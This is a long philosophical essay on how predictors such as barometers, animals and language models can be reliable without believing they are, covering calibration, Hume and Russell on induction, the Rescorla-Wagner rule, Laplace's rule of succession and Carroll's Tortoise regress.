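# Reliable prediction without a belief in its own reliability

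## Being reliable and believing that one is reliable

A system can predict well for years without believing that its predictions are good. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the eighteenth century, when David Hume wrote about the expectations of animals. Psychologists now study them in rats and monkeys, statisticians in weather forecasting, and computer scientists in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. All of these are predictors, meaning systems that produce expectations about what they have not yet observed.

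Suppose a household barometer has hung in the same hallway for thirty years, and wet weather has nearly always followed when its needle fell. The needle responds to air pressure. Robert Fitzroy's *Barometer and Weather Guide*, a manual issued by the British Board of Trade in 1859, explained that a falling glass "usually" foretells more wind or rain and a rising glass less. People know this rule and its exceptions, but no part of the instrument records how often it has been right. If it began to go wrong, the needle would move as freely as before, and someone in the house would have to notice the error and correct it. The Royal Meteorological Society's *How to set your domestic barometer* advises owners to turn a small screw at the back until the needle agrees with the nearest Met Office station.

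A system may make predictions, have a confidence signal, and believe in its own reliability, and these are easy to confuse. The hallway barometer predicts rain when its needle falls. A confidence signal is an internal quantity that varies with the chance of being right and affects the system's behaviour, whether or not the system has any belief about it. The barometer has no such signal, but an electronic weather station could have one if it had two pressure sensors and its display went blank whenever their readings differed by more than a set amount. A large difference usually means that a sensor is faulty, so the difference varies with the chance of error. A belief in one's own reliability is a state of the predictor that represents its predictions as usually correct and that the predictor can use in further reasoning. The family has a belief of this kind about the barometer and plans picnics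 by it, but neither the barometer nor the weather station has one about itself.

### Reliability, calibration and tracking

Reliability is how often a predictor is right over a stated range of conditions. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) say that a reliable way of forming beliefs would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations that people typically meet. A predictor's reliability can depend heavily on the range chosen. For example, a forecaster says "rain" or "dry" each morning for 300 days and is right on 270 of them, or 90%. On 240 of those days the wind was westerly, and she was right 234 times (97.5%). On the other 60 it blew from the north-east, and she was right 36 times (60%). If she moves to a coast where north-easterly winds blow half the time, and does as well as before in each kind of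 wind, she will be right on about 79% of days. Her reliability will have dropped by eleven points even though her method is the same. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a change between the conditions in which a predictor was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

The glass also often rises before a wet north-easterly wind and, as Fitzroy warned, "deceives persons who, from that sign only, expect fair weather". Height above the sea affects the reading too, lowering it by about a tenth of an inch for every hundred feet. If the family moves to a house 600 feet further up and doesn't adjust the screw, the needle will sit 0.6 inches too low. The usual range in Britain is only about an inch and a half, so the words on the dial will be badly wrong, but a fall will still mean roughly what it meant before. The barometer's reliability in the new house therefore depends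 on whether the owner reads the words or watches the movement. Philosophers use the term "generality problem" for the difficulty of choosing which description of a process to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that weather forecasts are better now than they were twenty years ago, so a figure for their reliability needs a date.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example that, of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% chance, 30% occur in the long run. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a farmer choose a day to cut hay. Her colleague says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet.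 He is also perfectly calibrated. If both have to turn their percentages into a plain "rain" or "dry", she will always say "dry" and be right on 140 days, while he will be right on 180. A forecaster can also be reliable without being calibrated, for example by claiming certainty every day and being right nine times in ten.

Someone who wants to know which predictions to doubt needs confidence that is higher for the right ones than for the wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property sensitivity and separates it from calibration. A predictor can keep one and lose the other, and calibration, like reliability, can hold under some conditions and fail under others. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a model that judges whether another model's answers are correct. The researchers set its probability scale on answers of mixed difficulty, then used it on hard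 problems, where 83% of the answers were wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the judge would still score the correct one higher about 89% of the time. But its scale no longer fitted the answers. Correct ones earned an average reward of 0.73 where a perfect judge would give 1, and wrong ones earned 0.41 where it would give 0. The proposed repair is to reset the scale on about a hundred hard answers that someone has already marked.

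A prediction tracks a fact if the prediction would have been different had the fact been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar condition in his account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

A famous set of forecasts shows how far tracking can part from a high score. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian research body CAWCR, gives the results for 2,803 forecasts:

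| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that anyone could reach 98.2% by always forecasting "no tornado". Judged only by the share of correct forecasts, someone who did this would be more reliable than Finley, but they would track nothing, since their forecast would be the same with a tornado on the way. Finley's forecasts did track tornadoes to some degree. He gave warning of 55% of them and raised a false alarm in under 3% of the cases where none came. The table is good evidence of tracking but not proof, because two things can vary together by coincidence. The barometer tracks air pressure very closely but tracks the weather only through air pressure, which is why it can mislead its owner when a wet north-easterly blows.

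### What the belief would have to do

To believe in its own reliability, a predictor must represent itself as something that can be wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated this in *Rational Animals* (1982) with a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. The man could be startled without thinking about his own mind, but to be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he must come to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. In *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995), Davidson imagined an animal that builds up a kind of map of its surroundings. The animal might use the map well and still have no idea that it is a map, or that maps can be mistaken.

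Davidson drew a much stronger conclusion from this. He held that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, and that only creatures with language have that concept. If he was right, a rat has no beliefs, including about itself. But he admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to grasp the contrast between belief and truth, and he offered an analogy instead of an argument. Most of the subject of this report would remain even if he was right, because a system can predict without having beliefs in his demanding sense, and a person can grasp that she may be wrong without having any view about how often she is.

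The belief that one is reliable should also change with evidence of error. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc.*, discusses evidence that people often get about their own thinking, such as learning that they have slept too little, lack oxygen or have emotional ties to someone involved. Such evidence may have no bearing on the question they are thinking about. A pilot who learns that the cabin is short of oxygen has learned nothing about how much fuel she has, but she has a reason to distrust the fuel calculation she has just done.

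Two philosophers have found problems with the idea that she should treat her own judgement as she would any instrument of known accuracy. Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, considers a person who regards her own opinions and someone else's as the readings of two thermometers. When they disagree, she apparently cannot favour her own unless she already has some reason to think hers the better instrument. Miriam Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, argues that the approach cannot coherently accommodate the idea that self-doubt about what rationality requires undermines a conclusion. Someone setting a barometer faces neither problem, because the Met Office supplies the standard.

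Finally, the belief has to guide when the predictor withholds a prediction or checks it. Even an accurate confidence signal can fail to do this. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), language models rated their confidence before and after solving problems. Their accuracy generally rose with their confidence, but low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any model, and several models reasoned for longer on the questions where their confidence was highest.

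A predictor's confidence may reflect how hard a question is in general rather than how reliable that particular predictor is. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a language model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Similarly, a student who can tell hard questions from easy ones has a useful skill, but all she learns about herself from it applies equally to the rest of the class.

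### Three questions

We can ask whether the system believes it is reliable, whether it needs that belief to know anything, and whether others may rely on it if it lacks that belief. People often answer one of these questions with evidence that bears on another.

Experiments are needed to find out whether a system believes that it is reliable. Confident behaviour is poor evidence of this belief, since a barometer's needle is just as steady on a day when it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the system needs the belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows this, while internalists hold that justification depends on reasons available to the believer.

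Whether others may rely on the system depends largely on what they know. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes a position called computational reliabilism, on which researchers may believe an AI system's results because the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the job of establishing this reliability to developers and to the authorities that use the system, because the people affected by its decisions cannot reasonably be expected to have the statistical expertise. Even a competent check has limits. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) observes that developers may test a medical model on data like its training data before doctors use it, and seldom afterwards. One reason to keep a doctor involved is that she may notice when the model's assumptions no longer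 hold.

A predictor can be reliable without believing that it is, or believe that it is reliable when it is not. A barometer has no beliefs about itself, but a family may still rely on it, at least in the house where they have watched it for thirty years. A gambler with a worthless system may be entirely convinced of his own reliability, but nobody should rely on his predictions.

### Why success alone does not produce the belief

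There is no general reason why a predictor that succeeds for long enough should end up representing its own success. Rewards such as food, survival or a training score depend on whether its predictions are correct, not on whether it represents them as correct. Two animals that expect food at the right moment eat equally well, even if only one of them has any idea that its expectations are usually right. Davidson similarly argued that learning and generalising, "no matter how successful by my standards", do not show that a creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is the case.

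Suppose a language model is trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that its answer is correct and *q* is the confidence it states, the expected reward is *p*. This does not depend on *q*, so training does not directly reward accurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining several passages of text. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Before training, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and afterwards it did so no better than chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy after training was 0.37, equal to the share of questions the model got wrong. A model that always claimed to be certain would produce the same figures.

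Damani and colleagues then trained the same starting model with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The expected reward becomes

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is greatest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the probability that the answer is correct, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model cannot gain by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as before, and the gap fell to 0.03. The model could evidently learn to state useful confidence but had no incentive to do so under the first reward.

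Rewards can also work against admissions of doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores, on average, a tenth of a mark more than admitting doubt. Where holding back is rewarded, however, training or natural selection can favour a confidence signal.

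Such a signal may still fall short of a belief in one's own reliability. In the study by Damani and colleagues, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened again to 0.21 on kinds of question the model had not trained on. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) suggests one reason, based on ten models trained to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence followed how often they were right on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

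## How a farm animal learns to expect food

Animals learn what to expect, whereas a barometer doesn't learn, so it responds to air pressure the same way throughout its life. Hume used animals to test his theory of how people reason about the world in *Of the reason of animals*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). One example is a dog that hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating. To form this expectation, the dog needs a present impression (the tone of voice) and past experience of beatings that followed that tone. If the master beats it after one signal for some time and then switches to another, the dog's expectations will change too.

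In Hume's view, the dog expects a beating when it hears the tone of voice because of custom, his word for a habit that repeated experience produces. The dog doesn't need an argument. To argue from past beatings to the next one, it would have to use a premise such as "cases I have not met resemble the cases I have", and Hume thought it obvious that no animal could establish such a premise.

Hume returned to the subject in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), in a section with the same title, *Of the Reason of Animals*. A horse learns how high it can jump and doesn't attempt anything higher. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Hume also gave another reason for denying that animals reach their expectations by argument. If there is a sound argument that nature will carry on as before, even a gifted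 philosopher would struggle to find it, so a horse can hardly be relying on it. He said that children don't rely on such an argument either, nor do most adults in everyday life, nor philosophers when they are not doing philosophy. A woman who puts the kettle on expects hot water without having any opinion about whether nature is uniform.

Hume argued from animals to people on the principle that an explanation of something they both do must work for both. He said that animals gave his system an "invincible proof", which is too strong, because two creatures can arrive at the same expectation in different ways, just as one person finds the station by habit and another by reading a map. But the animals show that a creature can have correct expectations year after year with no argument for trusting them, so a person's success is no evidence that she has such an argument.

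In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume explained why people reason so much better than animals. He listed differences in memory and attention, in how far someone can follow a chain of consequences, and in what people learn from books and conversation. He also mentioned a general habit of expecting the unknown to resemble the known, which lets a person learn from a single careful experiment. He described it as one more habit that people acquire by living in a regular world. It comes close to trusting one's own way of learning, but someone could have it without ever asking how often her expectations come true.

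### Russell on habit and inference

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell restated Hume's idea in terms of conditioned reflexes in *Philosophy* (1927), published in Britain as *An Outline of Philosophy*. Farm animals run towards the person who usually feeds them. At first they ran only towards food, but they have seen the farmer just before the food so often that he has become a "sign" of it, and they now react to him as they did to food. Russell called this kind of learning "physiological induction". A slot machine cannot learn this way, and he remarked in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that it will never start to work when merely shown a penny, however many pennies people put in.

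Russell gave the example of a child who hears the dinner bell and says "dinner". Russell thought that after enough dinners the bell can produce the word directly, without the child first thinking that the bell means dinner. Only years later, on reflection, will the child say that he knew dinner was ready because he had heard the bell. Russell concluded that the most elaborate induction developed out of the simplest learned reaction and does not differ from it in kind. Whether the step from bell to word counts as "inference" is a separate dispute, which Lewis Carroll made famous with a story about a tortoise.

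He was happy to say that the child knows dinner is ready, since the child acts as if he does. In this sense, he added, even a thermometer "knows" the temperature. One can use the word "belief" just as widely. *Bertrand Russell as a lay preacher* gives the example of a man who keeps holding up his umbrella after the rain has stopped. A false belief that it was still raining would lead him to make the same mistake, but he may not have thought about the rain at all.

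In the introduction to *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell traced the basic assumptions of science back to animal habits, such as expecting food with a certain smell to be good to eat. Later in the book he described a dog that becomes excited when it smells a fox. In his account, the dog does not consciously connect the smell with the fox, and there is only "A-perception and B-behaviour".

Russell then distinguished three stages in the development of expectation. At the first and most primitive, the presence of A causes an expectation of B, without any awareness that the two are connected. At the second, we believe "A is present, therefore B will be". At the third, we believe the general statement "if A is present, B will be", which we can believe even when A is absent. A chicken that runs to the farmer need only be at the first stage. A visitor who sees him coming and thinks "there's the farmer,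 so there will be food" is at the second, and someone who knows the farm's routine can state the general rule even when the farmer is away.

None of these stages includes a belief in one's own reliability, such as "My expectations about food are usually correct." A person could accept the general rule "If the farmer comes, there will be food" without having thought about her own record, because the rule is about the farmer and the food, not about her expectations.

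The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* that anyone who explains an animal's behaviour by saying it expects food still has to explain the expectation. One way to answer him is to give a rule for how expectations change.

### A rule for changing an expectation

The American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind in 1972. In its simplest form it is

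Δ*V* = *α*(*λ* − *V*).

*V* is the strength of the learned association, here how strongly the chicken expects food when it sees the farmer. *λ* is the outcome, 1 if the food comes and 0 if it doesn't. *α* is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between outcome and expectation that the chicken closes each time. Δ*V* is the resulting change in *V*. The table shows a chicken with a learning rate of 0.3 that starts with no expectation, gets food on five mornings and then gets none on the next two.

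| Morning | Food? | Expectation before | Gap | Change | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.34 | +0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.76 | 0.24 | +0.07 | 0.83 |
| 6 | No | 0.83 | −0.83 | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| 7 | No | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

The chicken learns less each morning because the food surprises it less. After *n* mornings with food, its expectation is 1 − 0.7*ⁿ*, which is 0.83 after five mornings. If the food then stops, the expectation loses 30% of its value each morning and is down to 0.14 after five mornings without food.

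If several signals are present at once, the gap is the difference between the outcome and the animal's total expectation from all of them. Suppose the food had continued, and on the sixth morning the farmer began to rattle a bucket as he came. The sight of him already produces an expectation of 0.83, so the gap is only 0.17. The bucket gains a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the farmer on the first morning. Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned very little about a light later added to the noise, although the shock followed the light just as regularly. This suggests that the outcome must also differ from what the animal expects, whereas Hume supposed that repeated pairing was enough to form a habit.

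The rule does not explain why a response that has died away can partly return after rest, as the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had found in dogs. It implies that an animal whose food has stopped gradually returns to its state before training. Pavlov's dogs must have kept something from their earlier training that a single number does not capture.

*V* represents how strongly the chicken expects food, not how accurate its predictions are. *V* settles near 1 in a yard where food always follows the farmer's arrival and stays at 0 in a yard where it never does, but the chickens in both yards are nearly always right. In a yard where food comes at random on half the mornings, *V* hovers around 0.5 and the chicken predicts no better than a coin flip.

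Someone who knew the rule could use these numbers to estimate how often each chicken would be right, because in a steady world expectations near 0 or 1 are more accurate than those near 0.5. If this difference affected the chicken's behaviour, for example by making it look for food elsewhere when its expectation was near 0.5, it could work as a confidence signal like those experimenters have looked for in monkeys and rats. The signal would be rough because the expectation is already 0.999 after 20 feedings, so a young bird expects food about as strongly as one fed 1,000 times. The expectation is also as strong as ever on the first morning without food, when it is wrong.

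The gap in the formula measures how wrong the chicken was, but it isn't a belief about the chicken's reliability, because the chicken uses it once, to adjust its expectation, and keeps no record of it. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed a different rule in 1980, in which an animal pays more attention to a signal, and so learns about it faster, if surprises have recently followed that signal. An animal that learned this way would keep a trace of its recent accuracy. In their theory, however, the trace only controls the speed of learning, so it also falls short of a belief in the animal's own reliability.

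The simplest neural networks learn by the same rule. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford University, published it in 1960 for networks with a single layer. If the error is half the square of the gap, ½(*λ* − *V*)², its slope with respect to *V* is −(*λ* − *V*). A small step downhill therefore changes *V* by *α*(*λ* − *V*), the rule Rescorla and Wagner later proposed for animals. Larger networks have many layers and up to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train them with backpropagation, which calculates how changing each number would affect the error.

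Language models learn to predict the next word through a similar correction. Training raises or lowers the model's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 for the word that came next, 0 for all others) and the probability the model gave it. Engineers usually plot the average error to monitor training, but the correction does not require the model to have any record of that error.

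### Why such habits are often right

An animal that learns in this way will usually be right if outcomes keep correcting its expectation and the world changes more slowly than it learns. Suppose we count the chicken as predicting food whenever its expectation is above one half. With a learning rate of 0.3, a well-trained chicken needs two mornings without food before it stops predicting food. If the farmer changes his routine once a year, it will be wrong on only a few mornings. If he alternates two days of feeding with two days without, it will be wrong half the time, because each change comes soon after its expectation has caught up with the last one.

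The animal must also do something that could show its expectation to be wrong. Russell retold the story of a pike separated from minnows by a glass partition. The pike bumped its nose on the glass for six weeks and then gave up. When someone took the partition away, the pike still left the minnows alone. Trying once more would have shown it that the glass was gone, but its habit kept it from trying.

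Russell argued more generally that animals' expectations are mostly right because animals with bad ones die. In *Human Knowledge*, as *Causal Knowledge is Primitive for Russell* (2012) points out, he traced our knowledge of general connections to animal expectations. He thought evolution had roughly fitted these expectations to the way the world works. In *My Philosophical Development* he gave the example of an animal that smells something and expects it to be good to eat. If it were usually mistaken, it would not live long. This can explain both inborn expectations and the ability to learn new ones. Hume had already compared the two, likening human reasoning to the instinct that teaches a bird to sit on its eggs.

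The argument from survival is weaker than it looks, because survival favours useful expectations, which need not be correct. Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a chicken runs for cover at every passing shadow, and one shadow in twenty is a hawk. If we treat its running as a prediction of a hawk, 95% of its predictions are wrong, but it will probably live longer than a chicken that waits to make sure. The argument also works poorly for farm animals, because breeders decide which birds have offspring. A farmer would have no reason to breed from a chicken that ran from him, even if it was right to expect that he would kill it.

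Russell admitted that the argument would be a poor answer to a sceptic who, like Descartes, doubted everything that can be doubted. Our evidence that animals with good expectations survived comes from past experience, and the sceptic questions whether past experience is a guide to anything else. Russell replied that we get nowhere by starting from such doubts, and should accept what seems to be knowledge unless we have a specific reason to reject it. This is sensible advice for people, but it would not have helped the chicken, because only the farmer knew the specific reason to reject its expectation of being fed for ever.

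### The chicken's record after 1,000 feedings

The chicken comes from *On Induction*, a chapter of Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell used the example to show that past regularities cause animals and people to expect more of the same, but that this doesn't settle whether they have any good reason to expect it. He thought we might be no better placed than the chicken when we expect the sun to rise tomorrow. This is the problem of induction, and Monteiro (2001) names Russell as one of the people who did most in the twentieth century to credit Hume with discovering it.

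Russell distinguished "past futures", days that were once in the future but have now happened, from "future futures", which are still to come. Past futures have kept resembling the days before them, and one might take this as evidence about the future, but Russell answered that the question is whether future futures will resemble past ones. The chicken could use the same evidence every evening to predict that the next day will be like the others, and it would be right every time except on the evening before it is killed.

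Russell thought we need a principle of induction. Under this principle, the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more likely they are to occur together again, and with enough cases the probability comes as close to certainty as we like. He argued that experience cannot prove the principle, because every argument from past cases to new ones assumes it. Suppose the chicken follows a similar principle. How confident should it be after 1,000 feedings without a miss?

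The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer to questions like this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that food comes each day with the same unknown chance *p*, whatever happened on other days, and that before the first feeding every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of 1,000 feedings in a row is then *p*¹⁰⁰⁰. Averaged over all values of *p*, this is 1/1,001. The average chance of 1,001 feedings in a row is 1/1,002. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of food tomorrow:

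(1/1,002) ÷ (1/1,001) = 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

Under the rule of succession, the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Statisticians can also set a limit on the failure rate without assuming which values of *p* were likely beforehand. They find the highest failure rate at which a perfect record would not be very surprising. If food fails to come with chance *e* each day, the chance of *n* days without a failure is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. This drops to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so after a perfect record they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 1,000 feedings the limit is 0.3%, which is higher than Laplace's figure of about 0.1% because it is a cautious upper limit and not a best estimate.

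Both calculations assume that tomorrow is like a fresh draw from the same source as the past days. Suppose the farmer has fifty chickens, feeds each one on 1,000 mornings and kills it on the next. If each chicken expects food every morning, their expectations will be right 50,000 times and wrong 50 times. That is one error in 1,001, almost exactly the rate the rule of succession gives for tomorrow. But each chicken makes its only mistake on its last morning, when there was never any chance of food, so the errors are not random.

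A long record of being fed also doesn't help much if the danger was always going to come late. Suppose the chicken starts out thinking three kinds of farmer are equally likely. A kind farmer will feed it every day until it dies of old age. A forgetful farmer misses one day in a hundred at random. A businesslike farmer will feed it every day for 1,000 days and kill it on the next. After 1,000 days without a miss, the chicken can practically rule out the forgetful farmer, who would manage that only about once in 23,000 times. Either of the other two would have produced the same record, so they are still equally likely, and the chance of food tomorrow is about 50%, not 99.9%.

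The economist John Maynard Keynes studied when repeated successes make a general law almost certain, and Russell summarised his answer in *My Philosophical Development*. The law must have some probability to begin with, and if it is false, the chance of seeing only successes must shrink towards zero as the cases mount up. That chance shrinks every day with the forgetful farmer, but with the businesslike farmer it doesn't shrink until the morning of the slaughter. In *Human Knowledge*, Russell concluded that nothing in the mathematics of probability makes an induction probable, however many favourable cases there are. Whether an induction is probable also depends on what the world is like, which we can't learn from the number of successes.

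Someone who does these calculations has to write down the assumption that tomorrow will be like the past days, and can then ask what would make it false. Engineers have to ask this about trained systems, which often meet conditions that were not in their training data. If the chicken has only an expectation that gets stronger with food and weaker without it, it cannot ask this question, because it cannot represent the thousand days as a sample or wonder whether the next day will be like them.

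Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, but added that someone who understood the solar system should be far more confident of tomorrow's sunrise than the number of past sunrises would justify. Knowledge of farming should instead make us less confident that the chicken will be fed. A neighbour who knows that the farmer kills his birds at about three years old would expect this one's feedings to stop soon, even after seeing the farmer feed it every morning.

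## Lewis Carroll's Tortoise and the belief that an inference is sound

Russell's child hears the dinner bell and says "dinner" without first thinking that the bell means dinner. Lewis Carroll had already shown, in his comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (*Mind*, 1895), that we cannot require every step of reasoning to include a belief that the evidence is good. His point bears on the objection that the child's response is only a reflex, and that a real inference would require the child to believe that the bell was good evidence of dinner.

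Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise dictates two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant that Z follows from A and B, and it agrees once he has written this down as a further premise, C. The Tortoise then points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them, so Achilles has to write that down too.

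| The Tortoise accepts | Achilles must add |
|---|---|
| A, B | C: If A and B are true, so is Z |
| A, B, C | D: If A, B and C are true, so is Z |
| A, B, C, D | E: If A, B, C and D are true, so is Z |

After adding D, Achilles protests that Logic would take the Tortoise "by the throat" and make it accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

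Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to Carroll's Tortoise puzzle in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle about a barbershop that he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the Tortoise puzzle as a classic.

Achilles is mistaken to accept C, the claim that the conclusion follows from the premises, as another premise. The Tortoise already has enough premises but isn't ready to infer the conclusion from them, and adding more doesn't change that. Similarly, a cook who won't follow a recipe won't start because someone adds a line telling her to follow it.

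People must be able to take some steps in reasoning without first believing that those steps are sound. If every step required such a belief, a person who acquired it would still have to get from the enlarged set of beliefs to the conclusion. That would be a new step requiring another belief, and so on without end, so nobody would ever reach a conclusion. But people do reach conclusions. The argument doesn't establish how many steps work without such a belief, or whether a person who takes one is justified.

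The same reasoning applies to a belief in one's own reliability. Suppose a chicken could expect food only after reasoning, "I have an urge to expect food, my urges of this kind are usually right, so food is probably coming." It would need to get from the first two thoughts to the third. If it could do this only by believing that such steps usually turn out well, it would never expect anything. A belief in its own reliability could help a predictor decide which predictions to check, but not every prediction can depend on such a belief.

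### Boghossian's taking condition

Even so, some thoughts follow others without being inferred from them. In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012), a philosopher at New York University, gives the example of waking up, remembering that it rained in the night and concluding that the streets are wet. He holds that this is an inference only if the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition.

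His best-known argument for it concerns a gloomy man. In Boghossian's (2018) *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought, because of its content, causes the second. But the man doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of suffering elsewhere, so Boghossian concludes that he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

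Boghossian also appeals to responsibility. We blame people for jumping to conclusions but not for digesting badly, because they don't control their digestion. He thinks this makes sense only if inferring is something a person does to work out what she has reason to believe, and the taking is her view of how to do that.

Boghossian knows that the condition invites Carroll's regress, which he divides into two problems. The first is how the thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she has to infer that they do, she must also take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases she has an intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion follows, and needs no argument for it. The second problem is how the taking then leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who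 intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and who acts on this general intention without stopping to reason.

Most everyday inferences are so quick that the thinker notices no such intuition. Boghossian says the taking is then tacit, like the steps for unlocking a phone, which people learn deliberately, then follow without thinking, and try to recall when the phone won't open. He extends this to children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and decides she must be behind a different tree, since she wouldn't have left it where she was hiding. Boghossian guesses that children pick up a general idea of one thing following from another at age three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality. He excludes animals because he doubts they could have done otherwise, and machines because we hold their designers or users responsible.

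In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies objects to both answers to the regress. The tennis player believes that the ball is coming to his left, intends to hit a backhand if it does, and so decides to hit one now. This looks like a rapid inference, so the example can't show how to do without inference. Smithies also argues that an intuition can support a belief without further argument because it is a conscious experience in which something seems true. A tacit state involves no such experience, so Boghossian cannot assume that it gives the same support.

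In his *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, Crispin Wright (2013) argues that the regress returns whether the thinker's taking is general or particular. If she takes it that all steps of a certain kind are good, she has to recognise that this step is of that kind and apply the general point to it, which is itself an inference. If she takes it only that this step is good, she needs a new taking for each of the endless inferences she can make, and it seems she could get these only by inferring them from something general. A defender of the view that inference requires a taking can reply that at some point one mental state guides the next without any assessment of whether it should. Wright accepts that this may be possible, but if it is, he sees no reason why an ordinary inference couldn't work that way from the start.

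### Doing without the condition

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, go through the arguments for the condition and find that what each one appeals to can be explained another way. *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, by Hlobil, develops one of these arguments. It would be odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of that. The taking condition would explain the oddness, since you would be contradicting yourself. But it is just as odd to believe something while thinking that you have no reason to believe it. We can't explain this by saying that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for the first, because the second would need a third. McHugh and Way think both combinations are odd because they are plainly irrational.

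They accept a claim weaker than the condition. Someone who makes an inference treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, and her inference is defensible only if they do. She can treat them this way without thinking about support, just as someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough even if she hasn't considered its thickness.

The remaining worry is that without the condition, inference becomes something that merely happens to us. Wright answers with the example of a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief are her reasons for going, and going is something she does, but she needn't think that they are good reasons. He suggests that to infer is to accept a conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises. This starts no regress, because the inference doesn't require a further mental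 state, such as a belief that the step is sound. Wright admits that he cannot say what it is to act for one reason rather than another. He also has difficulty with habitual mistakes, such as reasoning from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it didn't rain" to "the streets are dry".

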